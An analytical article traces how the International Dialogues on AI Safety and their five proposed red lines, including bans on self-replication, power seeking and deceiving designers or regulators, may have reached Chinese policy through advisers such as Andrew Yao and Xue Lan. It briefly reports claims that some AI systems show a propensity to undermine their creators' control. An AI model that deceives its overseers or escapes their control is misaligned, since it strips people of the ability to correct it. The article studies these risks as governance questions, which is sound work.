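# Chinese Advisers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Path of Red Lines into Chinese Policy

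## The dialogues, their red lines and the routes of expert advice in China

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where scientists and governance experts from China and the West discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and what governments should do to prevent one. Five took place between October 2023 and April 2026, and each ended in a signed statement. In the second statement, from Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do, whatever the benefit.

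Some of the Chinese signatories have standing with the Chinese state or access to it. They include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua; the public-policy scholar Xue Lan; and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Chinese officials now also speak of AI slipping out of human control. It is hard to establish that the signatories brought the language of red lines into party and state documents, because Chinese officials rarely disclose where their wording comes from and many people outside the dialogues had the same worries at the same time.

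Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference in writing policies and regulations. FAR.AI, the non-profit that then housed the organisers, quoted him in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, its account of the Venice meeting of September 2024. He named no policy or regulation, and as a founder of the series he is not a neutral source. But he is better placed than most to know, so his claim is worth investigating.

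### The five meetings

Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) and Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) convened the first dialogue and count as the founders of the series. FAR.AI organised that dialogue with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project inside FAR.AI, has run the series since 2024, with one or more partner institutions for each dialogue.

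From the start, the organisers wanted governments to listen. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) gives "inform intergovernmental processes" as one of the purposes of the first meeting. In diplomacy, such meetings are called track two dialogues, in which people who do not represent their governments, though some may once have served in them, talk across a border and pass on the results. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organisers published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also compares meetings between Chinese and American participants on catastrophic risk to track two dialogues.

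The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, dates it to 18–20 October 2023. The meeting's statement came out on 31 October, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, alongside CHAI's press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement (IDAIS, 2023) recommended mandatory registration of AI models above a certain capability level, independent audits of their developers, and red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them.

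The second meeting was held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research institute, as the partner, and Xue Lan among the governance experts. The participants asked governments to adopt and enforce five specific red lines. The September 2024 meeting in Venice turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for international emergency preparedness, convincing safety evidence from developers before they release powerful models, and research into ways of verifying that evidence. The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai addressed AI systems that deceive the people who build them. Its signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, and systems that are safe by design.

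The fifth meeting ran from 17 to 19 April 2026 at the Royal Society in London. The participants asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to work on preventing them, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from the institute that Zhang founded. All four founders of the dialogues attended. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Yao's institute, also lists London as the fifth meeting.

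The meaning of "red line" changed somewhat between these meetings. In Oxford it was a limit that nobody had yet specified, and if a system crossed it, its operators would have to switch off every copy. In Beijing it became a specific prohibition. By Venice the participants wanted some warning before a violation, so they added "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be getting close to a red line and stricter testing should begin. Anyone looking for the dialogues' influence in a Chinese document therefore has to ask which of these ideas is supposed to have reached it.

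### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the red lines. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and expected to extend it at later meetings.

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. Unless people explicitly approve and assist, an AI system must have no means of making copies of itself or of making itself more capable. This covers exact copies, and also the creation of new systems as capable as the original or more so.

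2. Power seeking. No AI system should take actions that "unduly" increase its own power and influence.

3. Assisting weapon development. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.

4. Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that lead to serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

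5. Deception. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

These red lines are narrower than they first appear. The replication line allows AI to help engineers build better AI, as long as people approve each step and take part in it. The cyberattack line covers attacks that a system executes by itself, so a tool that merely helps a human hacker would not cross it. A system crosses the deception line only if it can consistently fool the people responsible for it about four particular dangers, so a chatbot does not cross it just by telling a lie. The deception line also protects the others, because regulators test whether a system can replicate itself or break into a bank, and the results are worthless if the system can reliably fool the test.

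The red lines are also drafted unevenly, which matters for anyone trying to turn them into rules. Three of them (replication, cyberattacks and deception) concern what a system is *able* to do, which a laboratory can in principle test before release. The line on power seeking concerns what a system does, which may show only in use. The terms "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are not quantified. The signatories, aware of this, asked for methods that would make the lines measurable before any system came near them. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross the lines.

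Most of the remaining text is about enforcement. The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, and to align their domestic requirements. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a figure they had already used in Oxford.

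Some of the five red lines are more useful than others for judging Chinese uptake. Governments everywhere already feared that terrorists or criminals would misuse AI, so a Chinese rule against AI help with weapons or hacking would be unsurprising with or without IDAIS. Ministries less often write about self-replication, power seeking or the deception of regulators, so an official text that mentioned these would be harder to explain without IDAIS.

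### How expert advice reaches Chinese decision-makers

A Chinese professor can raise a risk with the leadership in several ways, some of which are much more visible to outsiders afterwards than others.

Ministries appoint standing committees of academics and company researchers, who comment on drafts and sometimes write principles in the committee's name. The Ministry of Science and Technology has had such a committee for AI governance since 2019. The committee's membership and finished documents are public, but not its discussions.

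The State Council, China's cabinet, has counsellors who can send proposals directly to its leaders. The premier appoints them, generally late in a distinguished career. The premier and other leaders also consult scholars less formally, for instance at symposiums with a dozen or so experts. The appointments and many of the guest lists are public, but the counsellors' proposals are seldom published.

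Advice also reaches officials through internal reports (内参, *neican*), which are short confidential memos from universities, think tanks and the state news agency. A leader who finds one useful may write an instruction in the margin, and ministries then have to respond to it. Chinese universities reward staff whose reports earn such an instruction, and some publicise it. Outsiders may therefore learn that a leader wrote an instruction on a professor's AI memo without learning what was in the memo.

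A very small number of experts lecture to the Politburo, the roughly two dozen top leaders of the Communist Party, at its study sessions. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary of what the general secretary, Xi Jinping, said, usually with the lecturer's name, but does not publish the lecture. The public can therefore usually learn who lectured and read what Xi chose to make public of his own remarks, but has to guess how the two are connected.

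Standards work is much more open. Technical committees, such as the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, assemble drafting groups from companies, universities and research institutes. They publish drafts for public comment, and a finished national standard lists the drafting organisations and individuals at the front. Readers can sometimes compare two dated drafts to see when a sentence was added, then check the list to see who worked on the standard.

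Finally, scientists sit in the National People's Congress, the legislature, and in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body with no power to make law. Members submit suggestions and proposals, mostly around the annual sessions in March, and the responsible ministry has to answer. Some proposals and answers become public. Because many members also describe their proposals to journalists, this is the most visible route, and perhaps the one whose influence is easiest to overestimate.

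The routes that lead most directly to China's top leaders leave the fewest traces. A missing paper trail is therefore weak evidence against influence through a counsellor's memo, and somewhat stronger evidence against influence through a technical standard. Officials also frequently call in experts to fill out a policy they have already chosen, so an adviser's phrase may appear in a finished document without the adviser having changed anyone's mind.

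### Four checks and the grades they yield

Because so much of the process is out of public view, a resemblance between an IDAIS statement and a Chinese policy text is weak evidence of influence on its own. Four checks help distinguish influence from coincidence.

The first is access, meaning whether a signatory could have reached the people who wrote the official text while they were still writing it. A seat on the relevant committee or a recorded meeting counts as access. The availability of a statement does not, because anybody in Beijing could read one. CHAI printed the Oxford statement in Chinese beneath the English, and Tsinghua AIR posted the London statement in both languages.

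The second is distinctive wording. The official text should share with the statement a phrase or idea that Chinese officials did not already use. "Red line" is weak evidence because the Chinese term, 红线 (*hongxian*), is common in government documents. For years, officials have applied it to the minimum area of farmland the country must keep and to land under ecological protection. A ministry that draws a "red line" for AI may only be using standard official language, so the content of the line is better evidence than the term.

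The third and simplest check is timing. The wording has to appear in official use after the statement, with enough time in between for someone to have added it. Large policy documents take months to draft, so an official text published a week after a dialogue was very likely not influenced by it.

The last check is whether there is a likelier source than IDAIS, which was never alone in raising these concerns. At a UN Security Council session in July 2023, Mozambique's representative spoke of AI models improving themselves in a continuous loop and proposed a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Britain's foreign secretary and the Brazilian delegate both raised the connection between AI and weapons of mass destruction. Chinese diplomats were present throughout. They also read foreign laws, company policies and papers by Chinese scientists, most of whom have never attended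 a dialogue.

Together, the checks give four grades. A case is graded *no sign* if the official wording is older than the statement, or if the two have nothing particular in common. It is *compatible* if access and timing both allow for influence but the wording is so general that an official could have written it without knowing of IDAIS. A *textual match* requires distinctive wording that appears after the statement. Two texts can match because both draw on a third, so the strength of this evidence depends on the search for a likelier source. *Documented* requires a direct record, such as a citation of the statement in an official document or an account by someone on the official side of how the wording got in. Zhang Ya-Qin's remark in Venice would not raise any case to this grade, because it is not about a particular text.

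The grades measure evidence of influence, so they may understate or overstate the actual influence. An internal report might have changed a leader's mind without leaving any trace, and that success would be graded "compatible" or worse. Influence may also be overstated, since organisers, universities and experts all benefit from a reputation for it. Language may also pass from the state to the dialogues, because Chinese scientists who help draft a statement know which phrases their government likes and may well include some of them.

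### A worked example: "human control"

The Oxford signatories saw a serious risk that future AI systems would "escape human control altogether" and wanted sufficient human control over the most advanced systems. Chinese official texts contain very similar language. A reader who began with documents from 2024 or 2025 could easily take this similarity for a success of the dialogues.

China had called for human control of AI before the Ditchley meeting, so the meeting cannot have been the source of that position. In 2021, a science-ministry committee issued ethical norms that required AI to remain under human control. On 18 July 2023, three months before Ditchley, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, addressed a Security Council briefing on AI. According to the English record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), he called for mechanisms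 of "risk warning and response" and for assurance that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He said that AI must not run away from us "like a wild horse" and that people must be able to halt it at critical moments. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences, which is about as close as he came to a red line.

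Three months later the language reached a higher level of government. On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). By ITU's dates, the scientists began their talks at Ditchley the same day. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) includes a demand that research and development bodies ensure AI "always remains under human control". Zhang Jun then had it circulated to the UN General Assembly with his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). All this happened before the Oxford statement came out on 31 October.

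"Human control" therefore fails the checks on timing and wording and is graded "no sign". China's existing norms were a likelier source for the phrase. If it did pass between the two sets of texts, it is at least as plausible that it passed from official Chinese usage into the dialogues.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was one of the two outside experts who briefed the Security Council that morning. Zhang Jun thanked him by name and said that the experts' insights were helpful. Zeng signed the Oxford statement in October, so at least one signatory had spoken about AI in front of Chinese diplomats before IDAIS existed. Zhang's speech was presumably ready before Zeng spoke, and nothing links its wording to him. But the episode shows why an adviser's influence should be considered separately from that of the dialogues. Some of the Chinese participants may have been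 pressing these concerns at home for years, and the meetings may have recruited people who were already persuaded.

Translation can mislead here as well. In the official English record, Zhang Jun asks for a "pause button", which might remind a Western reader of the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. (Max Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the Oxford statement.) But the Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), has 停止键, a stop button, and the other English version, Zhang Jun's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), also uses "stop button", so the resemblance to the letter comes only from the official English translation. The word 安全 (*anquan*) can also mislead because it covers both safety and security. Within a few sentences of the speech,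 the UN's translators rendered it both as "security", something to balance against scientific development, and as "safety", "the bottom line that must be upheld". The "safety" phrase sounds like a concession to AI safety researchers, while the "security" phrase is ordinary party language.

Zhang's speech and Xi's initiative give a fair picture of what Chinese officials were willing to say about AI risk before they could have read any IDAIS statement. The table compares their vocabulary with proposals from the first three dialogues that have no counterpart in either text.

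| Subject | Chinese official wording, July–October 2023 | IDAIS proposals without a counterpart there |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No risks beyond human control; AI always under human control | No self-copying or self-improvement without human approval and help |
| Stopping a system | People can press a stop button at critical moments | Immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies |
| Testing | Evaluation over the whole life cycle; management by level of risk | Developers prove to regulators that a system will not cross a red line |
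| Misuse | Terrorists, extremists and organised criminals | Substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction |
| Deception | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Systems that mislead their own designers or regulators |
| International bodies | An institution to govern AI, under the United Nations | Access to markets only for countries that pass an international audit |

As the left-hand column shows, by the autumn of 2023 China had already publicly supported human control, tiered management of risk, evaluation throughout a system's life and an international institution, so their recurrence in later documents is not evidence of the dialogues' influence. IDAIS first proposed "early warning" in Venice in September 2024, where it meant a measured level of capability that triggers stricter testing. But Zhang Jun had used 风险预警 (risk warning) fourteen months earlier, without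 such a threshold. A later Chinese text that mentions a "risk warning" system would therefore count as a match only if it also included the threshold.

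## The official standing of Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Fu Ying

Xue Lan chaired the science-ministry committee that called for human control of AI in 2021, more than two years before he signed his first IDAIS statement. Of the four advisers, he is the only one whose published biographies list a current post advising the Chinese state on AI. Yao is perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and has received a public letter from Xi Jinping. Fu is a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. Any of these credentials might lead officials to listen. They count differently under the access check because people outside the government can look up a committee seat, but don't know how often a minister asks a famous professor for advice.

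### Xue Lan's posts and the 2021 norms

Xue studies public policy. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. He now runs two of its institutions, Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance. These university jobs give him a platform but no formal say in policy.

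Schwarzman College's profile of Xue Lan also lists four positions connected with the state. He is a counsellor of the State Council and chairs the science ministry's National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance. He also helps to lead a State Council group that evaluates public administration as an academic discipline, and sits on the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for scientific societies. Only the counsellorship and the AI committee give him an obvious way to raise AI risk with officials. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government also lists a seat on a National Committee for Strategic Consultation and Comprehensive Review, but its bearing on AI is unclear.

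Xue still chairs the AI committee, according to Fudan University's July 2026 biography, *Xue Lan* (2026). He is probably still a counsellor too, but this is less certain, and an argument that depends on his holding the post in a particular month would be fragile. A 2026 conference biography from the University of Hong Kong (HKU) includes the post, but in almost the same words as the Schwarzman profile, so the organisers may have copied an older text. Fudan's shorter biography leaves it out. It is also unclear when he became a counsellor. He was not among the eleven people named in the State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020), so he must have joined in another round.

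Some of Xue Lan's other titles do not indicate standing in Beijing. For example, he will sit on the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration until July 2029, but he serves in a personal capacity after being nominated by the UN Secretary-General, according to Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*.

Xue had personal access to leaders long before the dialogues. On 17 January 2014, Premier Li Keqiang invited him and other experts to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, to comment on the government's draft annual work report. According to Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014), Xue talked about regulation, market conditions for innovation, and pay in education and medicine. The meeting shows that the government valued his advice, but it did not concern AI, and Li left office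 in March 2023, before the first dialogue.

More recently, Xue spoke at the March 2026 China Development Forum, an annual conference hosted by the State Council's think tank. He was on a panel about AI governance with Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology. Li said that people must firmly prevent AI from acquiring the ability to escape human control, according to a summary from the China Development Research Foundation. Xue thus has contact with former leaders of the ministry that his committee advises. But Li makes such statements publicly himself, so an official who wanted the idea would not need to get it from Xue.

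The committee's best-known publication is *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which it issued in September 2021. It has six basic norms, on human well-being, fairness, privacy, controllability, accountability and ethical literacy. The controllability norm gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction at any time and to halt the system. It also requires that AI always remain under human control.

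Most of that passage reads like consumer protection, and only the closing demand goes further. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, considers it the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI had entered Chinese policy discussion. Party leaders had asked for "controllable" AI for years, but he thinks they mostly meant that China should control the technology. He also notes that the norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

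Two years later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained nearly the same demand. Wording from an expert committee had reached the general secretary fairly quickly, which is a good precedent for what the IDAIS participants hope to achieve, although IDAIS was not involved. It is not publicly known who on the committee proposed the phrase, but Xue, as chair, presumably at least approved it. He may therefore deserve some credit whenever a Chinese document repeats the demand for human control, even where the dialogues deserve none.

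### Andrew Yao's prestige

Yao was born in China, spent about thirty years at leading American universities and won the Turing Award while there. In 2004 he returned to teach at Tsinghua, where he set up the "Yao Class", an extremely selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded prominent AI companies. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and thinks his views carry significant weight in policy circles.

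Andrew Yao is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of Artificial Intelligence, according to Tsinghua IIIS. He also heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the 2025 dialogue. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution that advises the government, but membership honours scientific work and does not give him a role in AI policy. None of these positions is a standing appointment to advise ministers, so his case under the access check rests on reputation and personal contact.

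The best evidence of such contact is Xi Jinping's reply to a letter from Yao, which Chinese state media published in June 2024. Xi praised Yao's teaching and research over the twenty years since his return to China and encouraged him to keep training scientists and pursuing innovation. Very few academics receive a public reply from the general secretary, and officials who read this one would have known to treat Yao with respect.

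Xi's letter was about education and science, not the dangers of AI. It came three months after Yao signed the red lines in Beijing, but the anniversary of Yao's return explains the date as well as approval of the red lines would. The exchange is good evidence that Yao could get a message to Xi. Yao wrote first and might have raised AI risk, but his letter is not public, so outsiders can't tell.

Yao also has a platform in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, though its official status is ambiguous. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, places him, Xue and Zeng Yi in CnAISDA's leadership.

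### A retired diplomat and a former company president

Fu Ying is the only one of the four who has held senior government office. She was ambassador to Britain and other countries, then vice foreign minister, and later chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, but she no longer holds any of these offices. She is now the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, a position that has brought her into talks with American experts on military AI. IDAIS lists no affiliation for her, although it gives a title for nearly every other signatory.

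Fu is not a scientist, so officials are unlikely to ask her whether a model can copy itself. She can probably judge better than the computer scientists which proposals the foreign ministry could accept and how to phrase them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, count her, Yao and Xue among the "policy entrepreneurs" of Chinese AI governance, people who promote an idea until a government adopts it. They describe Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, but they identify Fu by her former title. Any access she has now comes through former colleagues.

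Zhang Ya-Qin has the weakest formal claim to official standing of the four. Tsinghua AIR describes him as a chair professor, the institute's founding dean and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category reserved for people who are not Chinese citizens. Neither his institute nor IDAIS lists a Chinese state advisory post for him. He and Yao were senior advisers to the 2024 International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, but Britain commissioned that report, and Yoshua Bengio led it.

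His remark in Venice about governments' use of the IDAIS statements is weaker evidence because he held no known post that would have let him watch a ministry draft a regulation. He may have been repeating a compliment that officials gave the scientists.

### Who signed which statement

The table covers these four and three other signatories whose jobs relate to Chinese policy. For the first four dialogues, it follows IDAIS's published lists of signatories. ITU gives the same Chinese names for the Oxford meeting.

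| Signatory | Oxford, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Attended; signature uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Fu Ying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not confirmed |
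| Wei Kai | No | No | No | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Hu Naying | No | No | No | Yes | Not confirmed |

Zhang was certainly in Venice. A photograph published with Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay in *Noema*, shows him there with Yao, Bengio and Russell. Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), a notice on his own institute's website, lists him among the scientists who met there and reports that they signed the statement. But his name is missing from the list of signatories that IDAIS printed under the text, although the organisers have at other times counted him as one. A clerical error seems more likely than a refusal, since he praised the dialogues at the same meeting. Whether he signed makes little difference to the question of influence, since he plainly knew the statement and supported the series.

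Participants do not necessarily sign the dialogue's statement, however. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 dialogue, which his laboratory co-hosted, but IDAIS does not list him as a signatory.

Tsinghua IIIS's account of the London dialogue names Yao and Zhang as signatories. Neither that account nor Tsinghua AIR's mentions Xue or Fu. This omission does not show that Xue and Fu were absent, because both accounts come from institutes that Yao and Zhang founded or run, and those institutes had little reason to list colleagues from elsewhere in the university.

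Xue and Fu did not sign the Oxford statement, so they cannot be described as having brought it into the policies of late 2023. Both signed the five red lines in March 2024, so an official who talked to either of them after that could have heard about the list from a signatory.

### What they tell Chinese and foreign audiences

If the advisers warned only foreigners about catastrophe, their signatures would be weak evidence of what they tell Chinese officials. There is some reason to suspect this, because a warning about extinction helps a Chinese scientist find common ground with Bengio or Russell, while the government at home wants AI to drive economic growth.

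The strongest language that Yao and Xue have signed comes from an English-language paper they published in October 2023, with co-authors including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned that unchecked AI could lead to large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. It also called on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as the Oxford statement did shortly afterwards. This overlap makes the influence of IDAIS harder to trace, because a Chinese official could have picked up some of the same proposals from the paper, which some of the same people wrote.

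But Yao has raised the subject in China too. Sheehan finds that Yao began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, before an audience that included much of the Chinese industry, Yao and Zhou Bowen argued that AI research urgently needed to shift towards safety. Gao Wen, an equally well-connected computer scientist, told the same conference that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks, was a distant possibility. Chinese officials who followed the conference therefore heard both views from eminent scientists, and would not obviously prefer Yao's.

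In June 2025 Yao warned about large models that deceive people. MIRI cites the warning as an example of concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. More than a year earlier, Yao had signed a red line against systems that mislead their designers. The Shanghai dialogue took up deception a month after his warning.

Xue's record is more surprising, because his clearest warning appeared in the Communist Party's newspaper. In a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, he sorted the risks of AI into malicious use, loss of control and society-wide effects, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said humanity must retain ultimate control over AI systems. He then described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself "without any further involvement from human engineers". When the interviewer remarked that this would take people out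 of the loop, Xue called it "a stage that must be avoided".

Xue's warning is very close in substance to the first red line, which forbids a system to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. He did not mention IDAIS or use the term "red line", and he surrounded the warning with praise for Xi's foresight and China's leadership in governing AI. An interview is not a policy document, so it cannot be graded under the four checks. But it shows that a signatory can present the content of a red line to party readers if he does so in his own name and in the party's language.

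Xue does not say this to every Chinese audience. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* translates a speech he gave at a digital economy conference at Tsinghua, which was published in Chinese within days of the interview. He talked at length about how the car needed roads, insurance and traffic laws before it could change society, and argued that AI needs similar support. He hardly mentioned extreme risk, apart from a brief remark that people should keep final authority over decisions. He presented China's generally positive attitude to AI as an advantage.

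Xue's answers to Senator Bernie Sanders were also milder than the interview. On 30 April 2026 Sanders held a public meeting about existential risk from AI at the US Capitol and invited Xue to speak. According to the transcript in Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue blamed the fragmentation of international efforts on uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitical rivalry. He recommended that China and the United States work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. Sanders had asked him about cooperation and regulation, which may be why he did not describe how people could lose control of AI. Still, his institute put the stronger message in the title of its own report, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

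The record for Zhang and Fu is thinner. Sheehan includes Zhang among the senior Chinese figures who spoke publicly about AI safety in the first half of 2023, before IDAIS existed. By the time of the London statement, which Zhang's institute posted in Chinese in May 2026, the dialogues had moved towards threats familiar to interior ministries. The statement is mostly about criminals and terrorists. It warns that people with very limited resources could gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year, and mentions loss of control (失控) only as one of the broader future risks.

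The statements Fu has signed are the most direct evidence of her views on extreme risk. The strongest is probably the one from Shanghai, which IDAIS published in English and Chinese. It says that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, signed it in China alongside foreign scientists, which suggests at the least that she did not expect it to embarrass her former ministry.

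Yao and Xue, at least, mostly do not reserve their warnings for foreigners. The occasion and the question seem to matter more than the audience's nationality.

### Signatories closer to the drafting

The most prominent signatories are not necessarily the ones who write the rules. Three less famous signatories work in places where officials and engineers turn general worries into tests, standards or diplomatic positions.

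Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023 and has served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. By April 2026 he was also president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, and he spoke in that role beside Xue at Sanders's meeting. He said there that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

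He is also the most outspoken of the Chinese signatories. According to MIRI, he signed both the 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In an interview in March 2024, the month of the Beijing dialogue, he said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". Someone with these views is unlikely to write cautious official documents.

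Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI models. Wei directs its Artificial Intelligence Institute and chairs the general working group of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together Chinese AI companies and research bodies. Hu is a senior manager at the institute and leads an alliance group on AI security governance.

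Neither is nearly as famous as Yao, but their jobs could matter more for a technical rule. A Turing Award winner can tell a minister that deceptive AI is dangerous, but somebody at an organisation like CAICT then has to decide what counts as deception, how to test for it and what score a company needs to pass. If a red line ever becomes a requirement in China, people in posts like these will probably write much of it.

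IDAIS first lists both as signatories in Shanghai in July 2025, sixteen months after the red lines. Their signatures therefore cannot count as the link between the earlier statements and anything that CAICT or the alliance published before then.

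## Statements handed to Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai

Participants in the dialogues have twice presented a statement to Chinese officials in person, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. This is the most direct route from the dialogues to Chinese policymakers. An important Chinese text on AI followed each time, four months after the Beijing meeting and one day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. But most public information about these meetings comes from the organisers or signatories.

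### The Beijing meeting and the Third Plenum

The participants settled their text on the first day of the two-day Beijing dialogue. On the second, they presented the five red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads and discussed existential risk with them. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, and the discussion focused on the need for countries to cooperate.

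FAR.AI names only one guest, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, who is not an official. It gives no name, rank or ministry for any of the officials. IDAIS (2025) gives much the same account on its own website but doesn't mention Lee. A "senior official" could be a vice minister who helps write national policy, or the head of a city's science bureau. The organisers gave more detail about the Venice meeting, naming Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, among the people who joined the scientists on the second day. Serving Chinese officials may have agreed to come only if nobody identified them, which would be normal for a track two dialogue.

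It is unclear whether Geoffrey Hinton attended the 2024 Beijing meeting in person. FAR.AI lists him among those who attended, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes his trip to Shanghai sixteen months later as apparently his first visit to China. Concordia AI is an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. Hinton may have joined the Beijing meeting by video, or Concordia AI may be mistaken.

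Officials can also express enthusiasm without committing to anything. These officials were meeting famous foreign guests of a state-backed institute and had good reason to be gracious, and the organisers do not report any promises from them. For the access check, then, a real meeting probably took place, but outsiders cannot connect anyone present with the drafting of a later document.

The most important document that followed was the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's top leaders, held about once every five years, that sets the direction of economic and social policy. In the party's English version, the leaders call on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." This broadly resembles the Beijing signatories'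 earlier request that governments register and supervise the most advanced models.

The clause is a single line in a long document, and its position is the best guide to its meaning. It appears in a subsection on public security governance, right after a call for stronger cybersecurity. The subsection also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. He rules out censorship of AI-generated content because the document covers that elsewhere.

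The party's own explanations did not settle the matter. An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An opinion piece in the *People's Daily* came closer to the dialogues' concerns, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for general-purpose large models that people can control. According to Sheehan, neither discussed self-replication or the deception of regulators.

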